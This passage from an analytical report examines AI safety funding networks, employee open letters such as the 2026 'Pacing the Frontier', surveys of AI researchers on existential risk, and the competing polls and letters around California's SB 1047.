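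The personal ties are just as close. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from AI safety donors.) Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a large research organization, founded the Georgetown University center where two of Horizon's leaders used to work. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND has taken on Horizon fellows. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's investment make that hard to accept without qualification.

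### Disagreement inside the network

Moskovitz, the patron, is the most prominent dissenter. On the day Anthropic listed, the *New York Times* published a statement from him, reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said, and he called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. The couple had moved their stake, worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. This is a gap in disclosure, because whoever controls the nonprofit will have a great deal of money to give away.

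Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first while competing commercially.

SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, is harder to judge. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical commentary, its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and observes Anthropic's board meetings. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method. SaferAI has nonetheless issued three downgrades. The commentary argues that the arrangement would be wrong even if every rating were fair, just as a drug company's early investor should not quietly fund the institute that tests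 the drug. This objection about disclosure is sound, but the downgrades still count in SaferAI's favor on the dissent test.

Grantees also disagree about strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, while Redwood helps AI companies investigate their own systems. A funder that dictated a common line would probably not have ended up with such a deep division among its grantees.

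However, most of this dissent concerns Anthropic, and a group can attack Anthropic without contradicting Coefficient. The Horizon fellows who criticized apocalyptic arguments came closer to contradicting it, since those arguments were one reason for the seed funder's interest in AI. A current grantee's public attack on Coefficient's judgment would be stronger evidence of independence, but grantees tend to voice that kind of disagreement privately, as the NAACP's letters showed.

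### Looking for a hidden patron by subpoena

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas for private communications to nonprofits that had criticized its plan to become a more conventional company. It was then fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who also opposed the plan. NBC News counted at least seven recipients, including Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, and Johnston's Midas Project.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had entered the case by filing a brief against the restructuring, and it was reasonable to ask who was funding it and whether it was working with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, made the subpoena public that October. He said it also demanded private messages about a California AI bill, and he called it an attempt to intimidate critics. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk had not funded them. OpenAI produced no document to contradict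 them in the public argument that followed.

Similar records settled the Korean and net neutrality cases, but public officials collected those, whereas OpenAI was a litigant investigating its own critics. It was also testing only the theory that Musk was secretly funding them, so finding nothing would be little evidence about Coefficient or any other donor. The demands caused problems for their targets whatever they turned up. Johnston said that after the subpoena, the Midas Project found it almost impossible to buy insurance.

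## What researchers' open letters and surveys show

Advocates who depend on a few funders can still point to experts they don't pay who share their fears, usually by citing open letters. Thousands of AI researchers have signed warnings about advanced AI since 2023, and campaigners cite the totals as a scientific consensus. But a letter includes only people who agree with it, and mostly those an organizer approached. Surveys also reach researchers no organizer approached, including some who think the danger is imaginary.

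### Four letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Thousands of people signed, including many researchers and Elon Musk. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a guide written from the safety side, notes that Musk had just founded his own AI company, xAI, without announcing it.

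Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why countries might agree to a moratorium, lists the signatories as hundreds of leading researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

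In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. According to AISafety.info, the signatories came from different political and religious backgrounds and included scientists such as Stuart Russell. Their variety is good evidence that the worry crosses party lines. It adds little to the scientific case, because most public figures can't assess the technology and may be relying on the same few scientists.

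Other researchers immediately criticized the 2023 statements. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some of the main signatories could have paused AI development themselves. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Nearly all the critics complained that the letters neglected harms AI was already causing. Whittaker's point is a good reason to discount the chief executives' signatures, but it doesn't apply to university researchers, who had no training runs to stop.

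The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), who work at AI companies, wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they were not asking any company to slow down yet.

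Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the letter. Encode's *Donate* page lists funders that include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Tallinn's money. Encode refuses donations from corporations and from executives of the leading AI companies, but accepts them from ordinary employees. The Future of Life Institute organized two of the four statements and helps fund an organizer of *Pacing the Frontier*. By the dependence test, the letters are much less independent than their different names and signatories suggest.

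OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The day after its publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who signed in July 2026, and who didn't

In a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 (47%) and OpenAI 330. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

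Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company with the size of its staff, using staff numbers from LinkedIn and signatures from the letter's site on the evening of July 28. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the comparison in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signatories | Staff | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
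| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

About 96% of the staff had not signed the letter, but that doesn't mean they disagreed with it. Some had probably not seen it, and the staff totals, which come from LinkedIn, include salespeople and recruiters. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several co-founders had signed but more than nine in ten employees had not, which is mild evidence against pressure from company leaders.

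The organizers also chose words that many people could accept. Mowshowitz calls one phrase about "emerging risks" deliberately ambiguous. He thinks it was wise to avoid the word "pause" and leave the worst dangers unstated, because people with different fears could then sign together. Such wording makes it easier to collect a long list of signatures but makes the list less informative, for the reason Miller gave in his condition about shared standards.

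### Surveys of people nobody recruited

The most quoted surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group focused on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. For the October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

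*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

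Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions, so any gap between the groups came from the wording or from chance. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The wording affected dates even more. Respondents who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined answer of 17 years. The answers of those who were asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34 years. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, the forecast moved from 2047 to 2116.

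The framing effects are a reason to distrust any single number, though well over a third of respondents gave that 10% chance under every version of the question. A harder problem is that 85% of the people contacted did not reply. About half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more. Among everyone contacted, that share could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered, though it is unlikely to be near either end. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates, but they couldn't tell whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply.

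Sceptics may have been more likely to refuse the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had read the questions and declined because many took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024. To avoid prompting respondents to mention extinction, they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. In a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

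The researchers clearly dislike the safety movement's focus on long-term dangers, and they call the 3% figure a corrective to it. The result is compatible with the one from AI Impacts, since someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending civilization and still worry most about a flood of fake news, which is already happening. The team also put "alignment and control" in a separate category, with 4.0% of answers, so the share whose main worry was losing control of AI could be as high as 7%. Their response rate of 7.6%, about half that of AI Impacts, counts everyone who started the survey. Just over 5% of those invited finished it.

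| Question | Researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or something as bad? | AI Impacts, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| What one thing most worries you? | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3% named existential risk |

Both surveys predate the events of 2026, so they may understate present concern. More recent evidence comes from less neutral samples. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 specialists in AI risk. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for such work may be more worried than other experts. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life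 Institute supported that survey, as it did other items discussed here.

Self-selected groups can give much higher estimates of AI risk than AI researchers do. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The organizers think self-selection was one likely cause of the gap, though they used slightly different wording and AI had advanced in the meantime.

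The best sign that concern exists outside the safety movement is a survey from late 2022, before either of the 2023 letters. It covered 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for researchers who work on language software. *Measuring the Machine* reports that 58% found artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) concerning, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The letters can't have influenced those answers, although the respondents could have read earlier warnings by Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

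### Experts who reject the fear

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that expert estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist).

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview program popular with technology leaders. LeCun argues that engineers will develop AI gradually and that each new danger will bring a countermeasure, as happened with earlier technologies. He also expects that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that a self-modifying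 system would have to stay free of errors forever, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from mistakes. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast's debates on existential risk. Because these disagreements concern testable matters, the finding is some evidence that neither side is simply voicing a sponsor's interests. But the study examined only what people said, and paid speakers can also make testable forecasts.

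Many other doubters expected progress to slow. In an AAAI survey of 475 members, 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That view has weakened as AI has improved, and the July 2026 signatories took nearly the opposite position.

### How many opinions are in a thousand signatures?

Statisticians can put a number on how little the followers of Goldman's guru add to the guru's own opinion. Suppose each of n people makes an estimate that equals the truth plus an error. The errors all have the same variance, s², and the errors of any two people have an average correlation of r. The variance of the group's average is then

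s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the people were fully independent, the average of m estimates would have a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2 |

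If the average correlation between signatories' judgments (r) is 0.1, a thousand signatories count as about ten independent people, and another nine thousand would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. The formula is meant for numerical estimates, while a signature only records agreement, so the result is only a rough guide for open letters.

Nobody knows how strongly AI researchers' errors are correlated (r), and the letters can't be used to measure it, because people can agree completely when they have all looked at good evidence. The clearest test would be a track record. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents forecast when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website. If most of these forecasts turn out to be wrong in the same direction, the respondents' errors are strongly correlated, and their views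 on extinction may be as well. One weak sign of shared influence is that the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released in between, so the shared influence may have been good evidence.

Signatories' views may also be correlated because they share an employer. If r were 0.1 within each company and zero between companies, the signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would count as about 38 people, 9 or 10 from each company. That is nearly four times the figure for one big group. Johnston, who finds agreement between bitter rivals striking, would presumably favor a calculation like this. But the companies hire from the same laboratories and from each other, and their researchers read the same papers, so the correlation between companies is not zero.

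Adding people from outside a group provides far more independent evidence than adding more of its members. A hundred people from ten unrelated circles, with a high correlation of 0.5 inside each circle, count as about 18 independent opinions, compared with ten for the thousand signatories. The 2022 survey of language researchers therefore deserves more weight than its sample of 327 would normally get. A useful new survey would record researchers' employers, training, grants and contact with effective altruism, then compare levels of concern. If the concern were confined to people with those ties, r would probably be high.

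### Did effective altruists orchestrate the 2026 letter?

Wang describes the letter, the breach of Hugging Face a week earlier and the September resignation as opportunities that effective altruists used to build support for a slowdown. Wang traces the connection partly through the careers of Guidelight's leaders. Page Hedley has had an account on the main effective altruism forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and advises a forecasting institute funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. He was also a director in 2024 and 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, who had also worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, donated in April to a super PAC funded mostly by a group that Anthropic finances.

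These ties vary in strength. Hedley has long-standing links to the movement. The Longview grant is weak evidence about him, since Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley's directorship began. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to learn how to organize a slowdown.

Even the strong ties are weak evidence of how the signatories came to their views. If effective altruists had manufactured those views, the organizers would almost certainly have had ties to the movement. But they would probably have had such ties even if the employees were already worried and someone only had to collect their names, because the movement's donors have funded so much AI safety work. If those probabilities are 1 and 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, which would raise a reader's estimate that the views were manufactured from 20%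 to 24%. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, draws the opposite conclusion from the movement's closeness to AI companies, which also suggests that ties alone are consistent with almost any explanation.

The letter certainly took planning, and its organizers probably started before OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would have been hard to collect more than 1,100 names from competing companies, with OpenAI commenting on the wording, in the seven days after the disclosure. If they did start earlier, the breach helped the letter's reception but did not prompt it, and "premeditated" is a fair description, as it would be of almost any petition.

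The sequence of events suggests that the signatories' opinions were a response to public events rather than something anyone planned. Axios lists three public shocks before the letter. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The third shock was the July breach, which Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". People who watched these events from inside the companies had reasons for concern that did not depend on donors.

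Some signatories are also unlikely to have been recruited by effective altruists. A signatory at OpenAI who posts under the name viemccoy told her "accelerationist followers" that she did not favor stopping and would fight to ensure that any pause ended. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but that it would be negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained instead that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. If a network had controlled the message, one of its oldest organizations probably would not have criticized the letter line by line.

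To support the stronger charge, Wang would need evidence that signatories had shown no concern before an organizer approached them, that a funder had asked for particular wording, or that people were rewarded for signing. Interviews with a random sample of employees, including those who didn't sign, would help show when they became worried and why. At present, Altman's statement is the most direct evidence that an outside party influenced the text, and it points to a company rather than a philanthropic movement.

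### What employees stood to gain or lose

Signing was a safe choice at Anthropic, where the leadership had signed, and it may have helped signatories' careers. It could also serve an employer's interests. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the safety community of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic has replied that effective governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that set the same pace for every company would tend to preserve the leading company's advantage. But it does not explain well why 62 Meta employees signed, since Meta was funding the opposing campaign.

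Employees also had reasons to stay silent. Many hold shares that could lose value if governments slowed development, and some may have feared their managers, which would explain why almost a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names. Others worry that China would benefit from a slowdown. These deterrents make a signature somewhat credible, though much less so than giving up a job, as Jacob Coxon did in September after signing in July. Signing was made easier because the letter requested tools for a possible future slowdown and no immediate sacrifice from anyone.

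The same scrutiny applies to the other side's letters. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, an open letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, warning of misuse by authoritarian governments and criminals but denying that it had ever sought a ban. Companies that sell or build on open models have a commercial reason to sign such a letter, and companies with a lead in closed models have one not to.

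## California's SB 1047 and the use of polls and letters, 2024

The open letters of 2023 asked for action on AI in general terms. In 2024 campaigners were fighting over a specific bill, SB 1047, and each side used letters and commissioned polls to persuade California's politicians that the public supported its position.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit and keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control. The bill aimed to prevent disasters such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. According to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, the final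 version let the state's attorney general sue only once such harm had happened or was imminent.

The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 on the first count, and the Senate approved the final text 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a model's cost was a poor guide to its danger because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention public opinion, although both sides had spent months trying to measure or influence it.

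### Sponsors, opponents and their stakes

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. *SB 1047*, a supporter's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits them with many of its specifics. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction and had funding from Open Philanthropy. Encode, then called Encode Justice, now lists several AI safety donors among its funders. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, talked about holding "Big Tech accountable" rather than about extinction. None of the three groups sells AI, but a law would have been a victory for the causes their donors support.

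The opponents' financial interests were more direct. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had to comply with the law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but both had invested in OpenAI, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. Fortune (2024) reported that both firms and OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Andreessen Horowitz later became a major funder of election campaigns against AI regulation.

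Some academics also opposed the bill, including a group at Caltech and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford. Li attacked the bill in an op-ed, and according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, she failed to disclose that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her new company.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 organizations as registered supporters and 19 as opponents. The supporters included Redwood Research, FAR.AI and AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT. The opponents included associations of land title companies, fuel retailers and firms that supply roadwork barricades. These associations had no obvious stake in advanced AI and had probably joined the coalition for which the California Chamber of Commerce wrote. Both lists reflect the organizers' contacts as much as independent judgment, so counting the names on them has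 the same problem as counting signatories whose opinions are correlated.

### How wording moved support

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which polled 800 likely voters in May. The survey reported 77% support for requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release and to "add reasonable safeguards" if a system could "cause catastrophic harm to society". The question included no argument against the proposal.

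In August the Chamber of Commerce paid for a poll of 1,005 likely voters. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, told them in one question that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs, and in a later one that "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The poll found that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

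Neither pollster's memo named the client. The Chamber promoted its result in *Politico*'s California newsletter before publishing the full results. Wiener called the question the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen. In the strict sense, a push poll is a large number of propaganda calls disguised as a survey. This was a real survey with a loaded question. Its thousand interviews would persuade very few voters, and its main audience was the legislators who would read about the result.

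A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question's language came directly from the bill. The question described the fines about right. The version before the Assembly in June set penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model. But a company that can spend $100 million on training one model is not a small startup, and developers would mostly have written their own safety plans.

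The supporters' question was more accurate, but it mentioned none of the bill's drawbacks. Economic Security Project Action paid to use it again, nearly word for word, in a national poll in September. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reported that 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. By then the wording was slightly out of date, because it said the attorney general could hold companies accountable for failing to test or adopt safeguards, while the August amendments had limited such suits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option, and 80% said he should sign, which is the figure Economic Security Project Action put in its headline.

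Two other polls were closer to neutral. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter regulation, wrote one with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at the Mercatus Center and later joined OpenAI. Their question described the new state board and the lawsuits, and gave both the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and centralize power and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition.

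The other poll came from three California universities with no apparent stake in the bill. Hetrick (2024) reported in *Poll* that 56.9% of 1,685 likely voters supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it. His article summarizes the bill as requiring developers "to adopt safety measures" but doesn't print the poll question, so the question's wording may have slightly favored the bill's supporters.

The polls offered "neutral" or "not sure" in different ways, so the last column of the table compares only people who took a side.

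| Poll, 2024 | Who paid for or wrote it | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Sponsor of the bill | 77% | Not in the memo | Unknown |
| Rosenblatt, August | Opponent | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| YouGov, September (national) | Sponsor of the bill | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | One person from each side | 62% | 25% | 71% |
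| Three universities, September | Uninvolved researchers | 57% | 15% | 79% |

The sponsors' polls exaggerated support, but they were on the same side of 50% as the two fairer polls. The Chamber's poll was not.

### Opinions about a bill few people know

Any voter who firmly supported the bill should have said so however the pollster described it. Only 28% did after hearing the Chamber's description, so firm supporters were probably no more than about 28% of voters. By the same reasoning, the universities' poll suggests that firm opponents were no more than about 15%. The rest follow by subtraction:

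voters without a firm view ≥ 100% − 28% − 15% = 57%

The answers of more than half of likely voters seem to have depended on what the pollster had just told them. This is a rough estimate, since the polls reached different people at different times and legislators amended the bill between polls.

AIPI's earlier *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) supports the same conclusion. In July, it gave respondents arguments from both sides and found that 59% supported the bill and 22% were not sure. When the same people were asked whether their legislators should vote for it, support fell to 47% and "not sure" rose to 38%. Among the bill's separate parts, 74% liked "safety measures for advanced AI models", but only 53% liked a new state office to enforce them.

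Familiar names also had an effect. In the poll that Ball helped write, the bill led by 37 points on the first question. Later, after respondents read lists of its supporters, including Elon Musk and the *Los Angeles Times*, and its critics, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, the lead was 15 points, 48% to 33%.

A poll like this can show how voters would probably react to a fair summary, and so whether a legislator risks much by voting yes. In AIPI's July poll, 38% said a yes vote would make them more likely to support their representative, 16% said less likely and 47% said it would make no difference. Such a poll can't show that voters were asking for the bill, because many were forming a view during the interview. AIPI says its role is to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

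### Letters and their organizers

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Like the template comments in the AI dockets, copies of that letter show only that somebody was willing to send them.

Y Combinator wrote an open letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signers were real companies, and although the bill put no direct duties on them, many could have lost out if Meta or others had stopped releasing powerful open models. But Y Combinator, an investor, had organized the letter, which contained a serious error about what the law would do to the signers, so some founders may have signed because of a threat that did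 not exist.

Supporters organized on a similar scale. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes a press release in which the sponsors counted over 70 academics, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, over 180 artists, several unions and "77% of California voters" as supporters. The 77% figure came from the sponsors' own May poll. They still cited it after the veto, two weeks after the poll written with Ball had produced a figure 15 points lower.

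The employees had the most to lose, because most of their employers opposed the bill. Other positions are also hard to predict from funding. Musk endorsed the bill although it might have covered his own AI company. Anthropic first pushed for changes that weakened the bill, then wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group outside the AI safety movement, registered as willing to support the bill if legislators amended it. The chief executives of OpenAI and DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, yet OpenAI and Google opposed the bill.

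Eight Democratic members of Congress signed a letter asking Newsom to veto a fellow Democrat's bill. The American Prospect calculated that the letter's organizer, Zoe Lofgren, and two other signatories had received $4.2 million over their careers, including employee donations, from AI companies, their investors and software firms in industry groups that opposed the bill. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where technology workers would be among their main donors anyway, so the donations are weak evidence that money bought their opposition. Much of the reporting on the opponents' tactics, including *Lies and deception* and the Prospect article, comes from one journalist, Garrison Lovely, who sympathized with the bill, so the two articles should count as one source.

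### Claims that outlived their corrections

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim came from a clause that required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false, so a wrong prediction would not qualify. Wiener (2024) made this point in a public letter on July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. *SB 1047*, a page on a16z's site, made a milder claim that was closer to the bill's text, saying that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could send a developer to jail.

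The claim about startups is the clearest example of one repeated after a correction. The Assembly committee wrote in June that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups", and Wiener repeated this on July 1. The Chamber still mentioned "small startup companies" in its August poll. According to Brookings, Andreessen Horowitz misread the bill's definition of a developer when it replied to Wiener that the bill covered the fine-tuning (further training) of models regardless of cost.

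Critics also said that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off models that others have downloaded. Lovely calls this false, while Brookings is more careful. Legislators had narrowed the rule on June 20, before Li made the claim, but one phrase still seemed to cover every model until the final amendments, so a lawyer reading the text in July could have been sincerely worried.

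In correcting the two firms, Wiener wrongly told them that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed. According to the June committee analysis, the bill also allowed action over an imminent threat, and Brookings says that before the August amendments the state could sue over negligence that had not yet caused harm.

Some inaccurate claims still seem to have changed the bill. According to Brookings, legislators probably replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care" partly because people misread the original safety standard as a demand for certainty. Legislators also replaced the perjury clause with civil liability.

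The claims gained credibility as prominent people repeated them. By Lovely's account, Pelosi cited both Li's article and the House Democrats' letter, which wrongly said the bill would force companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its own letter, so the four objections were not fully independent. Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reports that the firm's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter in August, arguing that some of Wiener's legal claims didn't fit "a plain reading" of the bill.

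### The six tests applied to both campaigns

| Test | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The sponsors worried about AI before the bill existed. Many voters formed a view when a pollster called. | Trade groups objected from February. Andreessen Horowitz and startups became vocal in about May. |
| Dependence | Two of the three sponsors relied on AI safety donors, but the unions had their own money. | Many companies paid their own way, though shared investments linked several of them. |
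| Message | Two polling firms used almost the same question. | Form letters, and the same disputed claims in several places. |
| Disclosure | The sponsors were public, but the May poll memo named no client. | The lobbying was public, but the August poll memo named no client. |
| Independence | The universities' poll, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. | The Caltech researchers, and critics such as Ball. |
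| Dissent | Hard to see, because a grantee that disliked the bill could keep quiet. | Anthropic shifted toward support, and employees contradicted their employers. |

Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that trade groups representing the largest companies had opposed the bill since its introduction, and that startups objected later. This order is consistent with large companies recruiting smaller ones to a campaign, but also with founders first hearing about the bill when it passed the Senate.

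Neither campaign astroturfed in the sense of paying for fake citizens, but both hid the client's identity in a poll memo and kept using a misleading statement when better information was available. The opponents' statement was worse because it misdescribed the bill itself, while the supporters quoted a real result from a one-sided question. That difference is a good reason to trust the opponents' factual claims less, but it is weak evidence about whether their objections were sincere, because worried founders and paid lobbyists may both repeat an alarming claim without checking it.

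### The same methods on later bills

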